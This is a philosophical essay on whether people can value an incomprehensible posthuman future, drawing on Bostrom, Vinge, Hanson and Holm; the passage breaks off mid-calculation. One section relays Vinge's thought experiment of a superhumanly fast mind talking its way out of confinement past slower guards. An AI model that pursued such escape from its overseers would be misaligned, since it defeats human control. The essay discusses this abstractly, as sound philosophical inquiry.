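# Can present-day humans value a posthuman future they cannot comprehend?

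## The question and the argument in outline

Transhumanists hold that using technology to exceed human limits is possible and desirable. Many of them look forward to a transition, fast or gradual, from a world run by present-day humans to one run by much greater or very different minds. Some expect those minds to be posthumans, beings that descend from humans through biology or technology but are no longer human in their capacities or way of life. Transhumanists sometimes promise that this future will bring long lives without disease, and sometimes that it will bring a life better than anyone now alive could understand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes both promises in *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a short fiction narrated by a possible future self of the reader. The narrator urges the reader to defeat ageing and illness, and later speaks of "a beauty and joy here that you cannot fathom".

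If a woman with cancer is promised health and unfathomable joy in a posthuman future, she knows what health would give her. She has been ill, she has known people who died too early, and she could list what she would do with another forty years. She can also repeat that the joy will be better than anything she has now, and she may even feel excited about it, but she can't say what would be better about it. It is therefore unclear whether she values that future or only the words used to describe it.

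The philosopher Jonathan Lear faced a similar difficulty when he wrote about Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, whose whole way of life had collapsed. In a passage that The Marginalian (2016) reprinted, Lear describes a hope "directed toward a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand" it. He calls this radical hope and asks what would justify it. The Crow, though, had already lost their way of life when they had to hope for an unknown one, while people who welcome a posthuman transition still have theirs and may have to give it up.

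### The argument

Four steps turn the doubt into an argument. "We" are the humans alive now.

1. After a transition, the features that decide the future's worth will be beyond our comprehension.
2. We can positively value something only if we grasp the features that give it worth.
3. So we cannot positively value that future.
4. A transition that may destroy what we do value, for a result we cannot value, is a risk to us.

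To positively value something is to judge it good, prefer it, or care about it, for a reason one can give, so feeling thrilled by it without such a reason does not count.

In *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, the bioethicist Søren Holm (2016) reaches a conclusion similar to step 3, that assessing the ethical desirability of a posthuman future is "close to impossible". But someone who cannot assess a future cannot call it bad either, so the case against the transition rests on the other half of step 4, the loss of things people already value. If a transition left every living person and every present project untouched, steps 1 to 3 would justify nothing stronger than indifference.

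Step 2 is very old. Thomas Aquinas defends a version of it in *Whether knowledge is a cause of love*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, where he cites Augustine's line that "none can love what he does not know". He argues that a good can attract us only so far as we apprehend it. Students can still seek out a science they have not yet learned, he explains, because they already know what it is in general, or one of its effects, or that somebody has praised it. For example, some people love rhetoric knowing only that it enables a man to persuade others. Aquinas therefore requires some understanding of the good but not a full one, and much of the dispute over posthuman futures is about how much understanding is needed.

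### Four meanings of "incomprehensible"

Step 1 is also less definite than it looks, because writers on the subject call a future incomprehensible for at least four reasons.

A future is *unpredictable* when we cannot forecast its events. Nobody knows who will win a fair lottery, but everyone can imagine winning, understand what the winner wants the money for, and rank winning above losing. Unpredictability comes in degrees. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose location we cannot predict after one hour, although she will certainly have reached her destination after five. The part we can predict may not be the part that matters. In a shorter chapter also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom imagines technology spreading from Earth as an even sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. An observer could plot the sphere's edge for millions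 of years without learning whether it sustained any lives or what kind they were.

A life is *unimaginable* when we cannot picture what living it would be like. This is the meaning Bostrom mainly has in mind. Chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, and Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, suggests that humans may be as badly placed to understand posthumans. He compares the difficulty to visualising a sphere in 200 dimensions. No human can picture one, but a mathematician can define it exactly and calculate its volume. Bostrom adds that finite sentences of a human language might be able to express every concept posthumans have. So it may still be possible to explain an unimaginable life to us, and such a life may also be easy to rank. A man who has never had a kidney stone cannot picture the pain, but his doctor can tell him how it will go, and he has no doubt that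 it would be worse than an ordinary afternoon.

A mind is *uninterpretable* when we could not grasp its thoughts and aims even if someone explained them. Its behaviour can still be predictable. A chimpanzee in a sanctuary will never understand why its keeper files a tax return, but it can predict that she will bring fruit at eight. An uninterpretable mind's life is probably unimaginable, however, since it is hard to picture living a life when you understand none of its purposes.

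Two lives or worlds are *incommensurable* when no common standard ranks them as better, worse or equal. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, any small improvement to the legal career would make it the better one, and it does not appear to. Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Some think "better" is merely vague in such cases, or that the chooser lacks information. Ruth Chang argues that the two careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Whichever view is right, the person choosing can picture both careers and understand their aims.

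The argument works only if "comprehension" in step 1 and "grasp" in step 2 mean the same thing, and this is where it is easiest to equivocate. If the future is merely unpredictable, step 1 is easy to accept but step 2 is false, because parents value their child's future without being able to forecast it. If the future is uninterpretable, step 2 looks strong, but step 1 becomes a bold claim about minds that nobody has met. Unimaginability falls between these and is the hardest case to judge. Incommensurability hardly affects steps 1 to 3, because Raz's chooser can value both careers and say why. It does affect step 4, because someone who values both the present world and the posthuman one but cannot rank them has no ground for saying that the exchange is worth making.

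### Valuing, and good for whom

Step 2 also depends on which attitude is in question. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), the philosopher Agnes Callard says she believes that opera is valuable but does not value it herself. Her mother's love of opera would explain an expensive trip to Bayreuth, but Callard's friends would be baffled if Callard made the same trip. Valuing in this full sense, which Callard takes from Samuel Scheffler, has four parts: a belief that the object is good, an emotional sensitivity to it, a tendency to see it as a source of reasons to act, and a sense that all of this is warranted. It can be called "attachment" for short. A preference, by contrast, is a ranking, so a person can prefer one of two bad jobs without thinking it good or caring about it.

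Judging that a future is good seems to require the least understanding. Aquinas's student, who has only heard a science praised, might be able to make such a judgment. Preference requires a comparison, and transhumanists like to appeal to someone who has experienced both conditions. Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) opens with a remark by George Berkeley, who thought that anyone who had known what it was to be an angel for one hour would return to the brightest throne on earth with more loathing than people now feel on entering a dungeon. Berkeley may be right, but we have not had that hour, so we could share the preference only by trusting someone who had.

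Attachment looks the most demanding, since it is hard to be emotionally sensitive to something one cannot identify. Callard's own history complicates this. As a college senior about to start a doctorate in classics, she could have said only that she wanted "a fulfilling life", because she did not yet know what classicists find in their work. She could see enough good in it to want to learn more, and she worked at coming to care about it. She calls this aspiration. The abstract of her *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes a person acting on this kind of reason as pursuing a value while aware that her appreciation of it is defective and needs to improve.

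If aspiration is rational, then step 2 is too strong, because a partial and admittedly poor grasp can support a reasonable pursuit. It is less clear how far this applies to a posthuman transition. Callard was following generations of classicists and could stop, as she eventually did, whereas nobody has yet entered a posthuman world, and it may be impossible to stop halfway. The narrator of Bostrom's letter seems aware of this worry. He tells the reader "you don't have to understand what I think and feel", and promises that the change can be as gradual as growing up, with no precipice. Gradualness is therefore part of the case for valuing the transition, since a sudden one would give an aspirant no time to learn.

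Another question is whom the future would be good for. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Value Theory* (2008) separates what is good for a particular person from what is good *simpliciter*, or without qualification. A posthuman future might be good for us, the people alive when it begins, or for its inhabitants, who may be different people. It might also be good without qualification, which some philosophers understand as the sum of what is good for everyone and others as goodness from the point of view of the universe. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard deny that anything can be good without being good for someone. If they are right, a person who calls the posthuman future simply good still has to say whom it is good for.

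In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom imagines the entire present population killed instantly and painlessly and replaced with six billion very similar new people. The newcomers might do as well as the people they replaced, and total welfare might hardly change. Bostrom still thinks we ought to resist the replacement strongly, because human beings are not disposable. For similar reasons, he wants as many living people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman. He also allows that we might favour future people being posthuman simply because their lives would be more worthwhile, a reason that would hold even if none of us could join them.

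### What transhumanists hope for

Much of the transhumanist programme is perfectly intelligible. The transhumanist organisation Humanity+ writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that posthumans would be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, with far greater powers of thought and more refined emotions, such as more joy and less anger. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom offers something closer to a checklist. He calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of these characteristics:

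- a population of more than a trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large share of people whose mental abilities lie more than two standard deviations beyond the best that any human has today
- almost total control, for most people and most of the time, over what their senses take in
- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

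Bostrom admits that the list is vague and arbitrary. It describes a state of the world more than a kind of creature, so a trillion unmodified humans would qualify. Ending ageing would also be enough, since, by his estimate, people who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average.

Humans already have the concepts needed to understand a long life or the absence of misery. If such things decided the future's worth, step 1 would be false, so a defender of the argument has to deny that they do. A life of five hundred years can go well or badly. A mind far above the human maximum will presumably do something with its powers, and what it does may matter more than its health. The last item on the list leaves room for almost anything, and Bostrom warns against assuming that greater technological capability makes things go better. The familiar goods therefore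 give a reason to welcome the future only if they survive the transition and the unfamiliar part, which nobody can yet examine, does not outweigh them.

The main arguments in the literature bear on different steps. The novelist Vernor Vinge called the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and existing models of the future fail the Singularity, and the dispute over how much anyone can know about the world after it concerns step 1. Holm argues for the inference to step 3, since he thinks an opaque future gives no reason to pursue it. The philosopher David Roden proposes learning about posthumans by creating them, which would weaken the "cannot" in that step to "cannot yet". Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman challenges step 2 by arguing that people may already have reason to want goods they would want if they knew them. Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1998, and some of today's advocates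 of AI successors, try to avoid the same step by deferring to a better-placed judge about what is good. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who rejects radical enhancement, raises a problem that would remain even if step 1 were false, since a life can be intelligible and excellent and still be no good to a person who would have to become someone else to live it. Step 4 depends on what "a risk to us" means, because people who worry about existential risk want to prevent the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and a transition could end *Homo sapiens* and still fulfil all of that potential.

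## Vinge's world of merging minds and the dispute over whether it is unknowable

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, first described the Singularity in print in January 1983, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes his prediction that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the change to the centre of a black hole and thought it was already troubling science fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed an intervening nuclear war to stall progress and leave a world that readers could follow.

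Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds could design even better minds, a runaway process that the statistician I. J. Good had described in the 1960s.

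Vinge explained the likely speed of change by comparing how natural selection, humans and machines test ideas. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. Humans can test a plan in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would, he argued, leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. Writers who tried to work out the consequences felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but by 1993 even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall.

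A wall that stops novelists from extrapolating makes the future unpredictable, but the comparison with animals implies that posthuman minds would also be uninterpretable to us. Vinge liked to explain this by contrasting Mark Twain with a goldfish. Twain could not have forecast the twenty-first century, but if a time machine brought him here, someone could explain it to him in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy himself. Nobody could explain it to a goldfish, and Vinge expected humans to be in the goldfish's position. In a 1995 Wired interview, *Singular Visionary*, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2007 he told Reason magazine, in *Superhuman Imagination*, that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

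### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguishes minds that would only be faster than ours, which he calls weak superhumanity, from minds that would differ in kind. He argues that nobody could safely confine even the faster sort. Suppose you were locked in your house with little access to the outside world, and your guards thought a million times more slowly than you. You could spend ten years of your own time working out how to talk your way out, while only about five minutes passed for the guards.

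The guards could not predict your plan, but they would understand it if you explained it afterwards, because you want what any prisoner wants and you reason as they do. A weakly superhuman mind could therefore be unpredictable and very dangerous but still interpretable.

Strong superhumanity would take more than extra speed. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of "doggy living". The dog would have more time to think, but it still could not conceive of something like a postal service. He adds that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better, a remark he left out of the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993). This suggests that what matters is how a mind is organised. It also suggests a possible loss, since a dog rewired enough to understand a postal service might no longer care much about being a dog.

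The example of dogs and humans shows that minds can differ in kind, but not that a similar gap separates humans from greater minds. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a gap exists.

### The best case

Vinge's best case matters more to the question of value than his warnings do, because it removes the usual reasons for fear. He supposes that people get everything they could ask for. Humans become their own successors, and the memory of where they came from tempers any injustice. Those who prefer to stay as they are would be treated kindly, and may even appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. Anyone who wants to can live as long as the universe lasts.

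Vinge argues that a mind that keeps the same capacity cannot really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a tape playing in a loop than like a person. To go on living, it has to grow. He doubts that a mind that has grown enough can look back and have much "fellow-feeling" with the soul it began as, even though it would still have everything that soul had and vastly more. In the 1998 discussion of his ideas, he compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child includes whatever the embryo was, but it would be odd to congratulate the embryo on how well things had turned out.

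Forgetting might be an alternative to growth, but it would weaken a person's link with her past much as growth would. A woman who forgot most of each century might not notice that she was repeating herself, and might not mind if she did, but she would share few memories with the person who first wanted to live forever.

Like growth, the merging of minds threatens the link. Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. They could copy pieces of themselves and merge with one another, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He considers these features essential to the Singularity and writes that the new era would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be".

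Vinge says this world fits many of our happiest dreams, since it never ends and its inhabitants can truly know one another. It also looks a lot like the worst case he described earlier in the essay. There, the human race might die out, but he suggests it may be more frightening if larger minds kept minds of roughly human ability as working parts. Some would do nothing but process signals, and others would be so single-minded that today they would end up in a mental hospital. Both worlds contain human-sized minds inside much bigger ones. In the good world the smaller minds presumably joined willingly, but it is unclear what their consent means once they have merged with the minds that asked for it.

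### Why good and evil might not fit

Vinge concludes that a world of merging minds is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil" because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels. He doesn't work through an example, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose Ana copies herself on Monday so that she can work on two problems at once. On Friday the two copies merge, and the resulting mind remembers both copies' weeks. Nobody seems to have died, although there were two people on Thursday and there is one on Saturday. Suppose instead that one copy decides on Thursday that she doesn't want to merge, and the other merges with her anyway. This looks like a killing, but the merged mind has all of the victim's memories, including her memory of objecting, and no longer objects. To apply our ideas about murder, consent or promises, we need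 to know where one person ends and another begins, and in Ana's case there may be no fact about that.

Vinge thinks some notions of ethics would still apply. He mentions a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributes to Good: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He also suggests there might be rules for distinguishing self from others by how much information passes between them. He says much of what we value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never disappear.

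Knowledge may not have to belong to any particular person to be worth having. But in Vinge's world I can't be sure that any of it will be mine, and the person who hoped for immortality was counting on that. Vinge's conclusion is therefore narrower than it sounds. He gives a reason to doubt that the new world would be good for any particular person, because particular persons may not last, but he leaves room for it to be good without qualification. A philosopher who holds that nothing can be good without being good for someone would have to ask who that someone is, which raises the problem about Ana again.

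In his 1996 essay *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge offers a reason to like such a world. Even very different types of bacteria swap genes, so losers as well as winners can contribute to later solutions. Business corporations merge and split, and what a failed company learned often outlives it. Vinge imagines a similar network of billions of minds, which combine to tackle hard problems and later break up into "smaller souls". Those who lose a competition continue to take part. He admits that this would still be frightening, because it undermines the notion of a persistent self, but says it need not be cruel.

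A reader can see both the appeal and the drawbacks of competition in which nobody dies. If Vinge's sketch is roughly right, we can understand at least some of the features that determine the world's worth, and step 1 of the argument is too strong as it stands.

### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the concept properly. He invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and a two-week public discussion followed on the Extropians email list, where many early transhumanists met.

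Hanson's own comment criticizes the goldfish comparison for assuming that no creature can understand one much more intelligent than itself. He argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly, which humans can do. Human language can express an enormous range of claims, and the sciences of mind already have concepts for describing animals, computers and minds that nobody has built. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post from the same summer, Hanson (1998) suggests using those concepts to imagine a "zoo of possible minds". Understanding the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but he sees little reason to think that no one could explain them to us. One person might be unable to keep all the details in her head, but groups already understand things that no member understands alone. Hanson therefore expects the future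 to become gradually harder to understand the further ahead we look, with no point beyond which it is unknowable.

Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, made a similar argument from the theory of computation. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a simple general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can carry out any procedure any other computer can. Sullivan thinks many humans can act as computers of this kind. If so, a greater mind would differ from ours only as a new computer differs from an old one, and not in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. A newborn superintelligence might find our hardest theorems obvious and quickly go far beyond them, but a person with enough time and desire to learn could follow. Sullivan's "very vague thesis" is that all undamaged humans, and other thinking beings, "share the same area of comprehensibility".

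But a person can carry out a procedure without understanding it. A clerk could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and play very well without learning why any of the moves were good. And at one step a second, a clerk would need about 32 million years to do what a machine performing a million billion steps a second does in one second. So the Church-Turing thesis supports Sullivan only if someone can also turn such a long calculation into ideas small enough for a human to hold in mind. People often do this in physics and mathematics, but it doesn't follow that they always could.

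In his comment, Bostrom points out that total unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, however hard they tried. We would then have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since we could not anticipate how any of our actions would affect the result. This does not prove that prediction is possible, because we might really be that helpless. But such helplessness would be hard for Vinge to accept, since he compares humans to people who set off an avalanche and says that they are free to choose its initial conditions.

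Bostrom also suggests how to predict a posthuman future, in a passage that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quotes in *Unpredictability of AI*. People will build the superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. Unless someone makes a serious mistake, the superintelligences will keep these values and have the power to make the world fit them. Anyone who knew the makers' values would then know roughly what the world would become. If the makers cared only about pleasure, for example, the superintelligences would gradually turn matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure. We might be unable to calculate what form that was, and we could not imagine how such extreme bliss would feel. Bostrom allows that posthumans could be incomprehensible to us in this last sense, but thinks we could still predict much of their behaviour.

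The method requires minds whose basic values stay fixed. It is therefore least reliable in Vinge's best case, where two minds with different aims might merge and it is hard to say whose aims the new mind would have.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and denies that a posthuman future would be unpredictable. He says a prediction need not be certain and only has to identify some outcomes as more probable than others, as forecasts of the 1996 American presidential election did with Bill Clinton's victory. Physics and computer science already set limits on any mind, however great. It very probably cannot send signals faster than light, it cannot build a device that copies unknown quantum states, and even a quantum computer cannot solve some problems efficiently. Nielsen concedes that such limits are "arguably not so interesting", and he is unsure how much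 anyone can say about a posthuman world's social, political and economic institutions, which are closer to what people want to know about when they ask whether that world would be good.

### Vinge's answer

Vinge found it interesting that so many commentators had objected to unknowability, since in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that machines could match humans at all. He restated his position more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that his support for the stronger claim rested on intuition.

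He also described a greater mind that would be fairly easy to imagine. Most human mental activity happens outside awareness, and the same might be true of a superhuman mind. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, and the rest far more complicated and capable. Such a creature "would be a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Sullivan saw a precedent in large companies, whose chief executives have ordinary minds but make decisions based on more work than any one person could do or follow.

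This is the most helpful picture in the exchange for anyone who hopes to care about posthumans. If the self-aware part of such a mind is about the size of ours, it might have hopes and disappointments we would recognise, and we could be pleased when things went well for it. Its hunches might be right for reasons that neither we nor it understood.

Hanson ended his comment by asking Vinge to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to stop others from analysing the future. He quoted the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who complained that people use the word to end inquiry, just as Christians use "It is the Will of God". Sandberg was objecting to the effects of believing that the future is unknowable, but a belief can have bad effects and still be true. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death"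 if the change came slowly.

After reading the reply, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson now saw the disagreement as one about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to envision over a billion years, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge never quite gave up the stronger view. In a 2008 interview reproduced in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more inclined than most people to think that nobody could see beyond the Singularity, and he brought up the goldfish again.

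### Later work on the limits of understanding

Yampolskiy has since tried to prove part of what Vinge believed. He argues that if a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. Yampolskiy notes that the proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction of actions, so we could still make predictions that are better than chance, and we could predict outcomes. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew that it would try to win. The proof also does not address whether we could understand a decision afterwards. Weak chess players cannot predict a grandmaster's move, but many of them can understand it when someone explains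 it.

His companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He argues that some concepts might take an IQ above 250 to understand, and nobody has ever scored that high. Limited memory and attention might in practice prevent people from understanding even much easier concepts.

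This is a fair reply to Sullivan, who assumed that people had as much time and memory as they needed. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how hard a concept is, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require an IQ of 250. The definition also makes it easy for something to count as incomprehensible. Probably nobody completely understands a fully accurate account of how a large bank reaches its decisions, but customers can still find out why it refused them a loan. Someone who wants to know whether a posthuman world is good may likewise need only the main reasons.

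*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on understanding the inner workings of neural networks, states the disagreement more exactly. Machines use some concepts that humans share and others that humans do not understand. Some of the latter may be "alien concepts", which affect what the machine does but which humans could never understand. The opposing conjecture, Explanatory Optimism, is that humans could understand even a far more capable mind if they had enough time, good explanations, and tools to help with memory and thinking. Vinge's goldfish comparison in effect assumes that alien concepts exist, while Hanson and Sullivan assume Explanatory Optimism. It is hard to see how experience could ever prove Vinge's side right, because a concept that no one has yet managed to explain might still be explained later. The optimists could prove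 their case only by explaining one concept at a time.

### From understanding to valuing

We might predict a posthuman future perfectly and still learn little about its value. Hal Finney, who took part in the open discussion, observed that insects have crude but useful models of humans. Butterflies sensibly avoid large animals, since some people try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have dealt with us even more successfully. Finney concluded that we might predict some posthuman behaviour without coming close to appreciating posthuman thought. A butterfly could predict our behaviour perfectly and still know nothing of what makes a human life worth living. Nielsen's limits have the same weakness, since nobody will send signals faster than light in either a wonderful future or a terrible one.

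Bostrom's method bears more directly on value. If we know that future minds will aim at happiness, which we value, we have a reason to welcome the world they make even though we can't picture it. We would be like Aquinas's student, who knows in general what a science is about before learning any of it. This reason holds only while those minds keep that aim and mean roughly what we do by "happiness."

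If Hanson and Sullivan are right, we could interpret posthuman minds, and a posthuman could explain its aims to us. That would remove an obstacle to valuing their world without giving us a reason to value it. People often understand what others see in something and still reject it. A clear explanation of Vinge's merging minds might convince us that they lead very good lives, or it might confirm our worst fears about them.

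The argument from general reasoning shows at most that posthumans could explain their world to us once they exist. People who have to decide beforehand whether to bring that world about cannot ask them. Twain, similarly, could learn about the twenty-first century from people who lived in it, but not from anyone in 1880. Hanson's remaining disagreement with Vinge about timing therefore matters more than it first appears. If the transition took a century, people could meet slightly greater minds, hear what they had to say, and perhaps turn back. If it took weeks, most of the explaining would come too late to affect anyone's choice.

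A few contributors spoke more directly about whether to welcome the change. Yudkowsky welcomed it because he expected greater minds to be better judges of what is good. The novelist David Brin compared us to a parent who wants her children to be better than she is and may find it poignant to imagine them living almost like gods. But parents care about the future because of who will be living in it, and if minds merge and divide, it may be impossible to say which of them are our children.

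Alexander Chislenko explained most clearly why the change troubles people. Altering familiar things beyond recognition, even by improving them, looks much like destroying them. He called such change "death forward", and advised people to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as processes. Someone who managed this might stop dreading the transition, but the advice works by changing what she cares about, and gives her no reason based on her present values to want the transition.

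Vinge raised a doubt about relying on familiar goods. He had once suggested that after the Singularity people might be able to achieve any goal that a human can state and whose success can be measured, and then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" He accepted Nielsen's point that some clear goals would remain impossible. But if health, long life and plenty came easily, posthuman futures would differ largely in goals that nobody today knows how to state. Someone who welcomed the Singularity for the sake of her health would have a good reason, but it would apply only to the beginning of that future.

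In the 2007 interview with Reason, Vinge said that if the Singularity were a thousand years away, many people, including people like Benjamin Franklin, would see it as the improvement humans had been striving for. He was scared because it could happen in the next twenty years. A thousand-year wait would not make posthuman minds easier for us to comprehend now, but it would spare nearly everyone now alive from giving anything up for them. This suggests that much of the fear is about losing things people already understand.

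## Holm's dilemma: an opaque future gives no reason to pursue it

Anyone who urges others to help bring about the Singularity should be able to tell them why. Holm thinks the way its advocates describe it makes this very hard. If the Singularity is opaque, as Vinge's "opaque wall" suggests, nobody can point to anything beyond it that would make it worth promoting. If it is transparent enough for us to evaluate, we can look for reasons in the ordinary way, but then it is not the radical break its advocates describe.

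The dilemma concerns the reasons people have before the transition, so the fact that an opaque future may turn out to be wonderful doesn't resolve it. A woman who gets lost and meets her future husband is lucky, but she had no reason beforehand to get lost.

### Lions and wildebeest

Holm raises another problem, which would remain even if posthumans already existed and we could study them. We can tell a thriving lion from a failing one, but we can't rank a thriving lion against a thriving wildebeest. Skill at killing wildebeest is a large part of doing well as a lion but would do nothing for a wildebeest. If posthumans differ from us as much as these animals differ from each other, we might recognise a thriving posthuman but be unable to say that it was doing better than a thriving human. The two lives would be incommensurable, however well we could predict and explain them.

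Holm thinks we can't avoid this problem by imagining being each animal and asking which life we would rather have. If you imagine being a lion, you will probably give it human feelings, such as guilt about killing its prey. If you removed everything human from what you imagine, nobody would be left to compare the lives.

Zoo managers face the same difficulty. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, describes one who must choose between a heated rock for a lion and new logs for ten lungfish. Browning argues that if the manager decided by imagining both animals' lives, the answer would mostly reflect the manager's own preferences and biases. We can often measure how an animal is doing on a scale from its own worst to its own best, but we have no formula for converting one animal's scale into another's, as we do for Fahrenheit and Celsius.

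Browning uses two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, to show what a conversion would require. Suppose we score each otter's response to some crayfish by its heart rate and the noise it makes. Paddy scores 200 on a personal range of 15 to 350, and Sneezy scores 100 on a range of 2 to 180. These scores fit two different assumptions about how the otters feel. Each otter is a little over halfway up its own range, so if both can feel equally good and equally bad, they enjoy the crayfish about equally. If the same score always means the same feeling, Paddy enjoys them twice as much.

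Neither assumption helps much with posthumans. If we assume that humans and posthumans can feel equally good, we rule out the claim that posthumans at their best are happier than humans at theirs. If we assume that the same signs mean the same feelings, we need evidence that posthumans show their feelings as we do. Browning would look for that evidence in similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history. Posthumans would share our history up to the transition, but an engineer who redesigned them could make their smiles wider without making them happier.

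People who expect greater minds to have better lives need something like the view that species with higher cognitive or emotional abilities have a greater capacity for welfare. In a review of Tatjana Višak's *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, which challenges this view, Faria (2024) calls it the Difference View and describes it as the prevailing one. According to *Weighing Animal Welfare*, there is still no accepted method for comparing welfare across species.

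But both animals in Holm's example are thriving. A thriving lion is plainly better off than a wildebeest with a broken leg. We can see this without a conversion formula, because the lion's life is going well for the lion and the wildebeest's is going badly for the wildebeest. So a man in constant pain would probably gain by becoming a thriving posthuman, provided he would still be the same man. It is much harder to say whether people who are already doing well would gain.

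### Buchanan's objection and the problem of weighing

The comparison problem seems to assume that we can judge a life only by the standards of its kind. In *Human nature and enhancement*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2008) rejects a similar assumption about humans. He considers the worry that our nature determines what is good for us, so that if we changed it we could no longer tell what is good. He replies that we already judge human nature by a conception of the good, and find bad characteristics in it as well as good ones. For example, people who regret how easily humans turn on strangers are judging human nature by a separate standard, which they could presumably apply to posthumans too.

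Holm answers that even if we can list the ingredients of a good life without an idea of human nature, we still have to weigh them against one another. Suppose posthumans have ten times our knowledge and half our friendship. We know this would be terrible for a human child because we know roughly how much friendship children need. A posthuman might need very little friendship, or far more than it gets. Even with the right list of goods, we could not tell whether a creature was well off if we had no idea what sort of creature it was.

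This is a good reply to Buchanan when a change brings more of one good and less of another. It has little force when a change brings more of some goods and no less of any, since the result is then better however the goods are weighted. Rough weights can also be enough. People who disagree about how much friendship a brilliant career is worth usually still agree about which of their acquaintances have had hard lives.

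Adding up many lives causes a further problem. Holm asks us to compare one Earth with 135 copies of it. The copies are 135 times better than the single Earth if every copy counts in full. They might be 11.6 times better, which is about the square root of 135, if each extra copy adds something but less than the one before. Someone who values the Earth the way a librarian values a book might think the copies are no better at all, because duplicates add nothing.

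We know exactly what each copy in this example contains, so nothing about it is opaque. People disagree about how to count the copies, and learning more about the future would not settle that. The disagreement matters a great deal to transhumanists whose case depends on the size of the posthuman population. On Bostrom's checklist, a population of more than a trillion is enough to make a condition posthuman, but it doesn't follow that a trillion people are a hundred times better than ten billion.

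### An illustration in numbers

A gamble with invented numbers can show how much we would need to know about a future before we had reason to pursue it. Suppose the present world is worth 100 and will remain so if we do nothing. A transition has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in nothing, worth 0, and a 9 in 10 chance of producing a future worth V. To find the expected value of the transition, we multiply the worth of each outcome by its probability and add the results. The transition pays only if

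0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0 > 100, so V must be greater than about 111.

A future 5 per cent better than the present would not justify the risk, but one 20 per cent better would. If the future consisted of 135 copies of the present world, someone who counted every copy in full would put V at 13,500, and someone who scaled value by the square root of the number of copies would put it at about 1,162. Both would accept the gamble. Someone who thought duplicates added nothing would put V at 100 and refuse.

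**V is unknown.** If we estimate V by averaging its possible values, our choice depends on the range we assume. If we treat every value from 0 to 200 as equally likely, V averages 100, the gamble is worth 90, and we should stay. If we treat every value from 0 to 300 as equally likely, V averages 150, the gamble is worth 135, and we should go. But if we know nothing about V, we have no reason to stop at 200 rather than 300, or to start at 0, since some futures might be worse than nothing.

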